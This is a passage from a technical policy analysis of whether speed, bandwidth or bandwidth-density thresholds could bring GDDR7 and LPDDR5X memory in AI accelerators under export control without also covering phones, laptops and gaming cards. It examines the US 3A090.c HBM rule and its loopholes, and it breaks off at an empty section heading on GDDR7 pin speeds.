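# Technical thresholds for controlling GDDR and LPDDR memory without covering consumer devices

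## Memory types, bandwidth and AI accelerators without HBM

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast working memory beside the processor in most chips that train and run artificial intelligence. It is a kind of DRAM, the memory where nearly every computer holds the data it is using. Since December 2024 the United States has restricted sales of HBM to China to slow AI chip production there. The rule identifies HBM by its bandwidth per unit of area and does not cover the memory in phones, laptops and gaming cards. A treaty that counted a country's AI hardware by its HBM would cover much the same memory.

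Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia all offer accelerators (processors that speed up the arithmetic of AI models) that contain no HBM. Nvidia's use GDDR7, the graphics memory in gaming cards, while Intel's and Qualcomm's use LPDDR5X, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. A government that wanted to control these products could not just add GDDR and LPDDR to its list, because phone makers alone ship over a billion devices a year with some generation of LPDDR. It would need a speed, capacity or bandwidth threshold above which memory goes into AI hardware and below which it goes into consumer products. The engineering question of whether such a threshold exists comes before the legal one.

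HBM gets most of the policy attention for good reason. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a critique of the US controls, every major AI chip maker uses HBM, and it accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. The critique would close HBM-related gaps in manufacturing equipment, stockpiling and smuggling, but it does not mention GDDR or LPDDR. Omitting them was reasonable while accelerators without HBM were a small part of the market, but it is becoming less reasonable as more of these accelerators reach customers.

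### Dies, packages, modules and cards

A die is a single piece of silicon with memory cells on it. A package is the sealed component that a memory maker sells and a device maker solders to a board. It holds one or more dies. A module is a small, removable circuit board with several packages on it. The memory sticks in a desktop PC are modules, and servers have their own kinds. A finished card carries the processor, all of its memory, the power supply circuits and usually a cooler.

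A rule on loose memory parts applies before the memory is attached to a processor, so an inspector can check only the properties of the part itself. A rule on finished chips or cards can count all the memory available to one processor. Confusing the two has already caused problems with HBM. The December 2024 controls covered loose stacks but not those already built into AI chips. AI Frontiers recounts that several Taiwanese companies then reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that the product looked compliant and the buyer in China could remove the memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis judges that this particular loophole has closed.

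The trade press uses these terms carelessly, and a drafter who relied on it would make mistakes. *Intel leans on LPDDR5X to dodge global HBM crisis*, a Tom's Hardware article on leaked photographs of an Intel board, calls the board's packages "modules" and gives the size of each as both 32 GB and 8 GB. The correct size is 8 GB, because the card has twenty packages and 160 GB in total. Units also cause errors. Memory makers often count in gigabits (Gb) and device makers in gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so an 8 GB package is the same as a 64 Gb one.

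### How the three memory types differ

HBM gets its bandwidth from having many data connections to the processor. The manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies, runs tiny vertical wires through them, and places the stack next to the processor on a slab of silicon called an interposer. The short distances and fine wiring allow one stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200, to have 1,024 data connections. With so many connections, none needs to run especially fast, which also saves power.

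GDDR7 packages sit around the processor on an ordinary circuit board, where the wiring is much coarser than HBM's. Each package has only 32 data connections, so designers run each one very fast to compensate. GDDR7 is cheaper than HBM but slower overall. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that since 2016 Nvidia has roughly split its products between the two, with HBM in data-center processors and GDDR in desktops and workstations.

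LPDDR5X was originally developed for phones, where low power was the priority. Its connections run at roughly a third of the speed of GDDR7's, but its packages hold far more data. Those on Intel's accelerator hold up to 24 GB each, compared with 3 GB for the GDDR7 packages on Nvidia's largest workstation card.

Designers also add capacity differently with GDDR7 and LPDDR5X. With GDDR7, they can put two packages on opposite sides of the board and have them share one connection. This arrangement, known as clamshell, doubles capacity and leaves total bandwidth unchanged. LPDDR5X has independent 16-bit channels and cannot share a connection in this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel unveils Crescent Island, an inference-only GPU with Xe3P architecture*. To add LPDDR5X capacity, a designer has to give the processor more connections or use packages that hold more memory.

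None of these types has ever belonged to one market. The first product with HBM was a gaming processor, AMD's Fiji, in 2015.

### Calculating bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and processor in a second. Two quantities fix its theoretical maximum. Pin speed is the data rate of one connection, in gigabits per second (Gb/s), and bus width is the number of connections working in parallel, in bits:

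bandwidth (GB/s) = pin speed (Gb/s) × bus width (bits) ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts gigabits to gigabytes. One GDDR7 package at the common speed of 28 Gb/s therefore delivers 28 × 32 ÷ 8 = 112 GB/s. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has sixteen of these packages, for a total of 512 connections and 1,792 GB/s. A single HBM3E stack runs at 9.2 Gb/s per pin, about a third of the GDDR7 speed, but its 1,024 connections give it 9.2 × 1,024 ÷ 8, or about 1,180 GB/s, which exceeds the combined bandwidth of ten GDDR7 packages.

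The formula can also be rearranged to find a missing figure, which is useful because makers often publish only some of them. For example, Intel gives the bandwidth of its accelerator code-named Crescent Island, now offered as the GPU D-series, as 1.5 TB/s. *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* (Killian, 2026) gives the bus width of the first model, the D270, as 1,280 bits. Dividing the bandwidth by the bus width yields about 9.4 Gb/s per connection, and the nearest standard speed is 9.6 Gb/s.

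Before those figures came out, Tom's Hardware correctly counted twenty LPDDR5X packages in the leaked photographs, but it assumed 32 connections for each and estimated a bandwidth well under 1 TB/s. Each package had 64 connections, so the bus was twice as wide as estimated. Someone inspecting a board therefore cannot work out the bandwidth from the number of packages without data sheets for the package and the processor.

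Clamshell boards can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of bandwidth. Packages on these boards work in shared pairs, and each uses only half of its connections, so a GDDR7 package that supplies 112 GB/s on another board supplies only 56 GB/s. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation and server card that many buyers use for AI, has 32 of these packages. Multiplying 32 by 112 GB/s gives 3,584 GB/s, twice the card's actual bandwidth.

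### Why large models need bandwidth and capacity

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one), the processor has to read the weights it needs from memory, and a dense model needs all of them for every token. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, the figure also given in Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU*. A card with 1.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth can therefore give one user at most about eleven tokens a second, however fast its processor is at arithmetic. The H200, with nearly 5 TB/s from its HBM, could produce around 34.

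Operators ease this limit by serving many users at once, since one pass over the weights can then produce a token for each of them. They can also store the weights in fewer bits. Still, the processor in an AI chip often sits idle waiting for data, and the imbalance between computing power and memory has been growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the computing power of Nvidia's data-center processors, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. This lag is much of memory's appeal as a point of control.

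Capacity is a separate constraint, because memory must hold both the model's weights and the KV cache, a running record of each conversation that grows with the length of the text and the number of users. If these don't fit on one card, the operator must split the model across several, which then have to exchange data constantly. An ordinary PCIe 4.0 expansion slot carries about 64 GB/s, compared with about 900 GB/s for NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between processors, according to Tom's Hardware. The newer PCIe 5.0 doubles the slot's bandwidth, but that is still only about a seventh of NVLink's.

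Bandwidth and capacity needs rose together for a long time, but they have diverged in recent models. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which hold many weights but use only a small share of them for each token. In their presentation *Crescent Island*, Mohan and Jiang (2026) of Intel compared Llama 2 70B, a dense model from 2023, with Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights. Kimi K2 takes 7.5 times as much memory to hold but needs 4.4 times fewer bytes per token. From a baseline of 140 GB for Llama 2 70B, that is roughly 1,050 GB held and 32 GB read per token. Seven of Intel's 160 GB cards, or three of the 480 GB versions that its partners can build, could hold those weights, not counting the KV cache.

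Mohan and Jiang's comparison suits the product they were presenting, whose strong point is capacity. It also assumes the processor handles one token at a time. With many users, the tokens use different experts, and the processor ends up reading much more of the model. Still, the shift toward capacity is real, and it favors LPDDR5X, which offers a lot of capacity for little money and power. A control based only on bandwidth would target a quantity that matters somewhat less than it used to for this kind of work.

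The bottleneck also differs between the stages of a request. It is arithmetic when a model processes a long prompt, because the model handles many tokens in parallel, and bandwidth when the model generates its answer. Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX around this difference. It announced the chip in September 2025, with 128 GB of GDDR7 for the prompt-processing stage and shipping planned for the end of 2026. The company's plans have since shifted toward inference hardware based on technology it licensed from Groq, a chip start-up, and Rubin CPX is best treated as an announced design. The design still shows that the leading seller of HBM-based accelerators considered GDDR7 good enough for prompt processing.

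Training a model takes more memory than running a finished one (inference). Besides the weights, the system stores corrections to them and running averages of those corrections, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight in a common setup. A 70-billion-weight model therefore needs over 1.1 TB before it processes any data. No card without HBM holds that much, so the work must be split across many cards, and fast links between them become as important as the memory itself. For this reason, most accelerators that use GDDR or LPDDR are for inference. This limits their uses, but they are still important because inference makes up a large and growing share of the world's AI computing.

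### Ten products with GDDR or LPDDR memory

The table sets five AI products beside five that consumers buy. A dagger marks a value worked out from the other published figures.

| Product | Memory type | Packages | Bus width (bits) | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI hardware** | | | | | | |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | 32 | 512 | 28† | 96 | 1,790 |
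| Nvidia RTX 6000D (China) | GDDR7 | 28 | 448 | 28† (disputed) | 84 | 1,570 (disputed) |
| Intel GPU D270 | LPDDR5X | 20 | 1,280 | 9.6† | 160; partners' cards up to 480 | 1,500 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR5X | unknown | unknown | unknown | 768 | unknown |
| Moore Threads MTT S4000 | GDDR6 | 24† | 384 | 16† | 48 | 768 |
| **Consumer hardware** | | | | | | |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 16 | 512 | 28 | 32 | 1,792 |
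| Gaming laptop with RTX 5090 Laptop | GDDR7 | 8 | 256 | 28† | 24 | 896 |
| Phone with Snapdragon 8 Elite | LPDDR5X | 1 | 64 | 10.6 | 12–16 | 85† |
| PC with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | LPDDR5X | usually 8 | 256 | 8 | up to 128 | 256 |
| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | LPDDR5 | unknown | 1,024† | 6.4† | up to 512 at launch | 819 |

Any threshold has to deal with overlaps between consumer devices and professional or AI products. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 have the same bus width and pin speed, so they have the same bandwidth. The professional card has more memory because it uses higher-capacity packages and twice as many of them. The 2025 Mac Studio, though, has more memory than every AI product in the table except the AI200, and the phone's single package runs at a higher pin speed than the packages on Intel's accelerator.

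Sources disagree on the bandwidth of the RTX 6000D, a version of the RTX PRO 6000 that Nvidia cut down to meet US export limits. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* gives 1,570 GB/s, based on a teardown video that showed 28 of the 32 memory positions in use. Tom's Hardware, citing several sources, had earlier reported 1,398 GB/s. Nvidia has not published formal specifications, and the formula is consistent with both figures, since 448 connections give 1,568 GB/s at 28 Gb/s and 1,398 GB/s at just under 25 Gb/s. The teardown establishes the number of packages and the capacity but not the bandwidth, because a maker can run memory below its rated speed and a photograph of the board does not show this.

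The card did poorly in any case. Procurement sources in China called it expensive for what it did, and the Chinese authorities then told the largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. It also faced competition from a consumer product, the RTX 5090. US rules bar the RTX 5090 from China, but according to Tom's Hardware it sold there on the gray market for about half the card's price and by some measures ran the same AI tasks faster. Some sellers rebuilt it with 80 or 128 GB of memory. The table classifies products as "consumer hardware" by the use their maker sells them for, though buyers may use them for something else.

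The D270 is much harder to mistake for a gaming product. Its chip lacks most or all of the units that draw graphics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*. By mid-October 2026, engineering samples were on their way to server makers, cloud providers and software companies, according to ServerNews' *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ* (2026). Intel's own card has 160 GB of memory. Partners would have to make the 480 GB version, using 24 GB memory packages instead of 8 GB ones on the same bus.

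Qualcomm's AI200 is at a similar stage. In November 2026 Qualcomm let selected customers evaluate it through the cloud company Cirrascale. Qualcomm gave its capacity as 768 GB per card but did not give its bandwidth. Amir (2026), in *Qualcomm targets Nvidia, AMD, Huawei with Dragonfly AI accelerator rack*, reported 43 TB of LPDDR5X for a full rack, which would be 56 such cards.

The missing bandwidth figure matters because Qualcomm describes its later products as multiples of it. Qualcomm promises 18 times the AI200's "effective bandwidth" for the AI250 and 54 times for the AI300 (Mujtaba, 2026, *Qualcomm Dragonfly Ecosystem Enables AI Accelerators, Custom Silicon, Networking*). The gain is supposed to come from high-bandwidth compute (HBC), Qualcomm's design for stacking memory and computing circuits together. HBC has passed its first hardware validation, and samples of the AI250 should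 follow in the first half of 2027 (Liang, 2026, *Qualcomm validates HBC memory architecture, targets AI250 samples in 1H27*). Qualcomm presents HBC as a cheaper alternative to HBM4, the current generation of HBM. A regulator may consider it neither HBM nor ordinary LPDDR, which is one more reason to base thresholds on measurements rather than the names of memory types.

Chinese companies have their own accelerators without HBM. Moore Threads sells the MTT S4000, with 48 GB of GDDR6, for both training and inference. Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo carries up to 96 GB of LPDDR4X, an older low-power type, and reaches only 408 GB/s across its two processors. Both products are modest next to an H200, but they show that a designer who cannot get enough HBM can use GDDR or LPDDR instead.

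### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

One way a threshold can fail is over-inclusion, where it covers consumer products it was not meant to reach. Suppose a government wanted to stop the supply of LPDDR5X for cards like the D270 and restricted all LPDDR5X at 9 Gb/s or more. The rule would also cover memory for some laptops, because some versions of Intel's Core Ultra Series 3 laptop processors use LPDDR5X at up to 9.6 Gb/s (Intel, 2026). Raising or lowering the threshold would not help, because the laptop and the accelerator run their memory at the same speed.

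A rule is under-inclusive if it misses AI hardware, or memory for that hardware, that it was meant to cover. A rule based only on HBM misses the D270, even though the card is built solely for AI and can run models of up to 300 billion weights by itself.

The 9 Gb/s cut-off would catch the laptops but miss the memory on Huawei's Atlas card, since LPDDR4X tops out at less than half that speed. Makers also adapt their products to the thresholds governments set. Qualcomm already plans versions of its accelerators for China that stay under the US export thresholds, according to *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026). A cut-off therefore has to separate consumer devices from AI accelerators among the products on sale today, and still work when engineers design new products to avoid it.

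## How the US rule defines HBM by bandwidth density

One cut-off of this kind is already law. The US restriction on HBM is entry 3A090.c on the list of export-controlled goods and comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers US export controls. The entry's measure is called memory bandwidth density:

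memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the package or stack (GB/s) ÷ its area (mm²)

The US rule requires a license to export memory to China only if the memory's bandwidth density exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter. The simplest way to cover GDDR7 and LPDDR5X as well would be to lower that threshold and leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

### The wording of entry 3A090.c

The entry is a single sentence with the limit in it, and a technical note underneath settles most of the hard cases.

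When an HBM stack is sold inside a package, the exporter must calculate bandwidth density from the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the package. Because the package is larger than the stack, this gives a lower density, which slightly favors the exporter.

Under the note, any DRAM above the limit legally counts as HBM, whether or not it follows the HBM specifications published by JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards. A GDDR or LPDDR part that was fast enough for its size would therefore count as HBM without any amendment to the rule.

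The entry excludes HBM packaged with a processor if the combined product's main function is processing, but it covers HBM permanently fixed to a logic chip that serves only as a control interface. Without the second provision, the exclusion would exempt all HBM, because every HBM stack has a logic chip at the bottom to connect it to the processor.

The license requirement applies to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS presumes it will refuse a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, and presumes it will grant one to other companies operating there. Chinese companies' purchases in third countries also need a license. The rule also covers HBM made abroad with US technology. Without that coverage it would achieve little, because three companies account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to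 AI Frontiers, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

The limit of 2 was still in force in December 2026. In the meantime, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had amended other parts of entry 3A090, including the paragraph on powerful processors. The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips mentions 3A090.c only to exempt it from a new data-center control, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the official summary lists no change to the HBM limit.

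### Why BIS chose density

BIS rejected a limit on the bandwidth of each stack, which would have been easier to write, because a chip designer could get around it by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

If the limit were 1,000 GB/s per stack instead, an HBM3E stack at 1,180 GB/s would need a license. A manufacturer could avoid that requirement by splitting the same memory into two stacks, each with half the connections and half the area. Each stack would deliver 590 GB/s, and the processor would still receive 1,180 GB/s. The split would not change the bandwidth density, because each stack's bandwidth and area would both be halved.

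BIS's other reason for using bandwidth density was that the threshold would apply narrowly to HBM. It argued that makers optimize HBM for very high bandwidth, unlike "general consumer-grade" DRAM. It also said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded 2 GB/s per square millimeter.

Even for HBM, the bandwidth density threshold was not enough by itself to keep consumer goods out, and BIS needed a provision about the finished product. That provision is part of a temporary general license in the same rule, which lets some companies keep using suppliers in China until December 31, 2026. BIS made the license's conditions looser for HBM because HBM may end up in consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI. Once the HBM is inside such a product, the product may go to any destination, subject to any other controls on it.

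### License Exception HBM

Some memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter can still go to China without an individual license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter if the sale meets several conditions.

The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a list of allied countries. The buyer must be the company that designed the chip the memory will go into, not a distributor. The seller must ship the memory directly to the site that will package it with the chip. The finished chip must normally stay below the US limits on computing power.

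A packaging site with a US or allied owner then confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks in them and compares the total with the number shipped. If they differ by more than 1 percent, the seller must stop dealing with that designer and packaging site until it can explain the difference, and must report to BIS within 60 days if it can't.

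Counting works for HBM because it has few sellers and packaging sites, and each stack is expensive enough to be worth tracking. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year. The same procedure would be impractical for LPDDR5X, which goes to phone and laptop assemblers by the billion, with distributors in between. A lower bandwidth density limit would need a different exception, and the existing rule offers no obvious candidate.

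### The density of HBM, GDDR and LPDDR

The table applies the BIS formula to the main memory types. The footprints are typical outside dimensions, and individual products vary. HBM4's footprint is an assumption, set a little larger than HBM3E's because HBM4 has twice as many data connections. The HBM3E bandwidth comes from Siemens (2026), and the HBM4 bandwidth comes from Micron, which gives it as more than 2.8 TB/s.

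| Memory | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Footprint (mm) | Area (mm²) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | about 11 | assumed | 140 | 2,800 | 20 |
| HBM3E | 9.2 | 11 × 11 | 121 | 1,180 | 9.8 |
| HBM2 | 2 | 7.75 × 11.87 | 92 | 256 | 2.8 |
| **US limit** | | | | | **2** |
| GDDR7, top speed in the standard | 48 | 12 × 14 | 168 | 192 | 1.14 |
| GDDR7, common speed | 28 | 12 × 14 | 168 | 112 | 0.67 |
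| LPDDR5X, flagship phone | 10.6 | 12.4 × 14 | 174 | 85 | 0.49 |
| LPDDR5X, Intel D270 | 9.6 | 12.4 × 14 (assumed) | 174 | 77 | 0.44 |
| GDDR6, Moore Threads MTT S4000 | 16 | 12 × 14 | 168 | 64 | 0.38 |

The BIS limit separates HBM from GDDR7 well, since HBM2, which dates from 2016, is above it and GDDR7 reaches only a third of it. To reach the limit of 2 GB/s per square millimeter, a GDDR7 package of this size would have to deliver 336 GB/s, or 84 Gb/s on each of its 32 connections. That is three times the common speed, and the GDDR7 standard stops at 48 Gb/s. The package dimensions are rough, but a 20 percent error in any footprint would leave every row on the same side of the limit.

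The license exception's limit of 3.3 falls between two versions of HBM2 with the same footprint. The version running at 2 Gb/s per pin is below the limit, while the 2.4 Gb/s version is slightly above it at 3.34. An official notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, describes the eligible memory as "certain less advanced HBM units", which on these dimensions means the slower HBM2. A footprint only about 2% larger, 94 mm² instead of 92, would bring the faster version under 3.3 as well.

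### Lowering the limit

The limit would have to drop below 0.67 to cover the GDDR7 on Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. A limit of 0.6 would also cover the GDDR7 on the RTX 5090 and in gaming laptops, which runs at the same 28 Gb/s in packages of the same size. Laptops with the RTX 5090 Laptop processor also use 3 GB packages, the same capacity as those on the RTX PRO 6000. A supplier could fill orders for both products from one production line.

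A limit of 0.6 would still not cover the LPDDR5X on Intel's D270. Covering it would require a limit of about 0.4, which would also include the memory in flagship phones, since on these figures that memory has a higher bandwidth density than the D270's. The lower limit would also cover faster GDDR6 in consumer products, such as the 18 Gb/s memory in Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro, which has a density of 0.43. It would not cover the 16 Gb/s GDDR6 on Moore Threads' training card, which has a density of 0.38.

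The order of the two LPDDR5X rows depends on the assumption that both packages have the same footprint. A smaller package on the Intel card would reverse the order, but the rule still would not reliably separate AI cards from phones, because phone makers can buy small packages too. LPDDR5X comes in a modest range of standard sizes, and AI hardware does not need a particular one.

Density has a more basic limitation for these products. Because it does not depend on the number of packages, manufacturers cannot get under a density threshold by splitting an HBM stack, but the threshold also fails to cover designs that get high bandwidth from many slow packages. The D270's twenty packages together deliver more bandwidth than an HBM3E stack, but at only 0.44 GB/s per square millimeter, because they take up about 3,500 mm² of board, compared with 121 mm² for the stack. Intel had room for them because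 an expansion card is far larger than an interposer.

So BIS's argument for density applies to HBM but not to GDDR or LPDDR. On an interposer, bandwidth per square millimeter largely determines how much bandwidth a chip can have. Area is less scarce on a circuit board, and designers reach other limits first, such as how many connections fit along the processor's edge and how much power they draw. A density limit for board-mounted memory would restrict a property that designers of AI cards can do without.

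### Larger packages and slower ratings

Bandwidth density is bandwidth divided by package area, so a manufacturer can lower it by making the package bigger. The package consists largely of plastic and a small circuit board with solder balls underneath, and enlarging it doesn't require changing the silicon.

Enlarging the package to lower its bandwidth density is not much of a threat for HBM3E. To bring a 1,180 GB/s stack down to 2 GB/s per mm², the package would have to grow from 121 to 590 mm², or about 24 mm on each side. HBM4 would need 1,400 mm². HBM depends on very short wires to the processor, so a stack in the middle of such a large package would probably not work at full speed. The package would make sense only if the buyer planned to open it and remove the stack, and US law separately prohibits transactions meant to evade the export rules.

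A GDDR7 maker could easily avoid a limit of 0.6 GB/s per mm² by enlarging the package. At 28 Gb/s per pin, the memory falls below the limit once the package exceeds 187 mm², which would mean lengthening it from 14 to 15.6 mm. The solder balls could stay where they are, and board designers would only have to leave slightly more space between packages. Any limit set just below the bandwidth density of the product it is meant to catch has this weakness, because a small increase in area is enough to avoid it and costs almost nothing.

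The numerator has a similar weakness. For processors, the technical notes to 3A090 require the exporter to use the highest computing rate theoretically possible, and to assume it is the highest that the manufacturer claims. The note on HBM specifies only bandwidth in gigabytes per second, which could mean the labeled speed or the highest speed the hardware can reach. An HBM3E stack labeled for 1.8 Gb/s per pin would have a nominal density of 1.9, though BIS would be unlikely to accept such an obvious understatement. But a GDDR7 package relabeled from 28 to 25 Gb/s would fall below 0.6, and 25 Gb/s is a believable speed for a GDDR7 product.

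Clamshell boards raise the same question because each GDDR7 package on them uses only half its connections. On an RTX PRO 6000, a package has a bandwidth density of 0.33, half the figure for the same package before it is mounted. A rule on loose parts has to count all of a part's connections, since the exporter may not know what board it will go on, and the drafter would need to state this in the rule.

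### Bare dies

Memory makers also sell tested dies without packages to customers who do their own assembly. The technical note defines area only for a "package or stack", and a single die is neither. If an exporter treats a GDDR7 die as a stack of one, only the die's own area counts, and the bandwidth density more than doubles because the die takes up less than half of its package.

At 28 Gb/s, a bare GDDR7 die reaches the existing limit of 2 if it is no larger than 56 mm². Data sheets give package dimensions but rarely die size, which can be roughly estimated from capacity. Another part of the December 2024 rule classes DRAM as advanced when it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. A 16-gigabit (2 GB) die at that storage density would measure 55.6 mm², so its bandwidth density at 28 Gb/s would be almost exactly 2.

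Real GDDR7 dies are probably larger, since the circuits for such fast connections take up space. At 0.2 gigabits per square millimeter, a die of the same capacity would measure 80 mm² and have a bandwidth density of 1.4 at 28 Gb/s. It would need 40 Gb/s to reach 2. On either estimate, bare GDDR7 is close enough to the limit that a faster or smaller die could cross it. That die would then need a license before packaging but not after.

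Dividing by die area also gives the memory in a gaming card a higher bandwidth density than the memory in a card for large AI models. The 3 GB dies in the RTX PRO 6000 hold 50% more data than the 2 GB dies in the RTX 5090, which makes them larger, but their connections run at the same speed, so their bandwidth density is lower. A limit on bandwidth density could therefore restrict exports of bare dies for the gaming card but not for the AI card.

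LPDDR5X is further below the threshold of 2 GB/s per mm². A typical die has one 16-bit channel, which delivers 19.2 GB/s at 9.6 Gb/s per pin. The die would have to be smaller than 10 mm² to reach the threshold, and a 16-gigabit die is several times that size. A bare stack of four such dies comes closer, at roughly 1.4 GB/s per mm², because it delivers about 77 GB/s over perhaps 56 mm². Memory makers are developing stacks with wider connections for phones and headsets, and some of those could exceed the threshold and count as HBM under the rule.

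Another gap is that the density limit, which was written for finished stacks, does not clearly cover HBM dies shipped before assembly. These dies lack the logic die through which a finished stack communicates, so they have no obvious bandwidth to put in the formula. Other US controls on chip production may cover such shipments.

The rule also mixes units in one of its two density measures. The limit on stored data is in gigabits per square millimeter, but the note explaining the calculation says to measure capacity in gigabytes. Following the note literally would make every part appear eight times less dense than it is. The size of the limit makes it clear enough that gigabits are intended. Such errors would matter more in a rule that extended to ordinary memory, because thousands of exporters would be doing the calculation themselves.

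### DRAM attached to a processor

Once HBM is in the same package as a processor, 3A090.c no longer applies, and entries 3A090.a and 3A090.b determine whether the chip needs a license. Their main measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, which is enough on its own for the chip to be controlled. Chips with a lower TPP are covered if their performance per square millimeter of logic is high enough. No chip with a TPP below 1,600 is covered, whatever memory it has.

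BIS reasoned that these controls on finished products were sufficient, so it focused on HBM sold by itself. They are sufficient for powerful AI chips, but a weak processor with a lot of HBM falls under the limits on computing power, and the limit on memory does not cover it. The Taiwanese companies that reportedly sent Samsung HBM to China on simple processors used this gap.

There is only indirect evidence that the trade has stopped. SemiAnalysis inferred this from the companies' revenues, which had returned to normal, and AI Frontiers points out that the incentive remains because foreign HBM performs much better than China's own. BIS had already told chip makers to suspect a controlled product when a chip combines HBM with more than 50 billion transistors, but that warning would not have helped because a simple processor has far fewer. AI Frontiers proposes a new warning about orders in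 which the memory would be easy to remove, along with investigations of the companies involved, rewards for whistleblowers and a 60 percent increase in BIS's budget. A limit on a finished chip's total DRAM bandwidth would close the gap more directly, because it would count the memory's bandwidth no matter how weak the processor is.

The exclusion also depends on a judgment that no measurement can settle. The logic die under an HBM stack used to do little more than pass signals along. For HBM4, manufacturers are moving it to more advanced production processes, and some customers want their own circuits on it. With enough computing circuits, a memory stack becomes a processor with memory on top, but the rule's only test for this is whether processing is the "dominant function". A product classified as memory needs a license if its density exceeds 2, while the same product classified as a processor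 may not need one if its TPP is low.

Bonding DRAM directly onto a processor allows thousands of connections across the whole face of a die, so these designs can easily reach a high bandwidth density. For example, 2,000 connections at only 1 Gb/s each deliver 250 GB/s, which over 100 mm² is a density of 2.5 GB/s per mm². A DRAM die made for bonding would probably count as HBM if someone exported it alone, as long as BIS accepted a single die as a "stack". Qualcomm's HBC, which combines stacked memory with computing circuits, would more likely fall under the TPP limits when it ships inside a finished AI250.

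The exclusion would be harder to defend for GDDR and LPDDR. A government that restricted loose GDDR7 would surely exempt gaming laptops, even though they contain the same packages. HBM is difficult to remove from a properly built AI chip because the manufacturer has bonded the memory and the processor to the same piece of silicon. But repair shops remove and replace GDDR packages with ordinary equipment, and the sellers in China who rebuilt RTX 5090 cards with extra memory did much the same. Laptops would be too expensive a source of memory for anyone to fill a data center that way. Older or damaged gaming cards would be cheaper, and a threshold for loose parts would not cover them.

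## Cutoffs on pin speed and bandwidth per package

Makers can get under a limit that depends on package area by enlarging the package. A drafter could prevent this by limiting pin speed or the total bandwidth of a package instead. Both limits look easy to enforce, since GDDR7 makers put the pin speed in the part number.

### Speed grades and memory controllers

Memory packages of the same design can differ in speed because the silicon varies slightly from one die to the next. The maker tests finished packages at set voltages and temperatures and sorts them by the fastest standard speed at which they work reliably. The speed at which it sells a package is called the speed grade. Micron puts the grade at the end of the part number, so a GDDR7 part ending in -28 can run at 28 Gb/s per connection and one ending in -32 at 32 Gb/s. Samsung's equivalents end in SC28, SC32 and SC36, according to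 Wccftech's *Samsung Officially Starts Mass Producing 24 Gb GDDR7 Memory Chips*.

A package's speed grade is a lower bound on its maximum speed. A package that passes at 32 Gb/s also passes at 28 Gb/s, and the maker may well sell it as the 28 Gb/s grade if most customers order that one.

The speed at which memory runs depends on the memory controller, the part of the processor that sends commands to the memory and sets the timing. The Samsung packages on Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card are rated for 32 Gb/s, according to TechPowerUp's *ASUS GeForce RTX 5080 Astral OC Review* (2025). TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Founders Edition Review* explains that Nvidia chose to run them at 30 Gb/s. The card's 256-bit bus therefore delivers 960 GB/s, rather than the 1,024 GB/s it would deliver at the rated speed.

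A rule would also have to define its limit in Gb/s per data connection, because memory sends several bits in each clock cycle and sellers differ over which clock they count. A distributor's listing, Fusion Worldwide's *K4VAF325ZC-SC28*, gives the clock of Samsung's 28 Gb/s grade as 3,500 MHz, while hardware sites often give 14,000 MHz for memory running at the same speed. Leaks about phone chips give 5.3 GHz for LPDDR5X that transfers 10.6 Gb/s.

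### Pin speeds of GDDR7 cards

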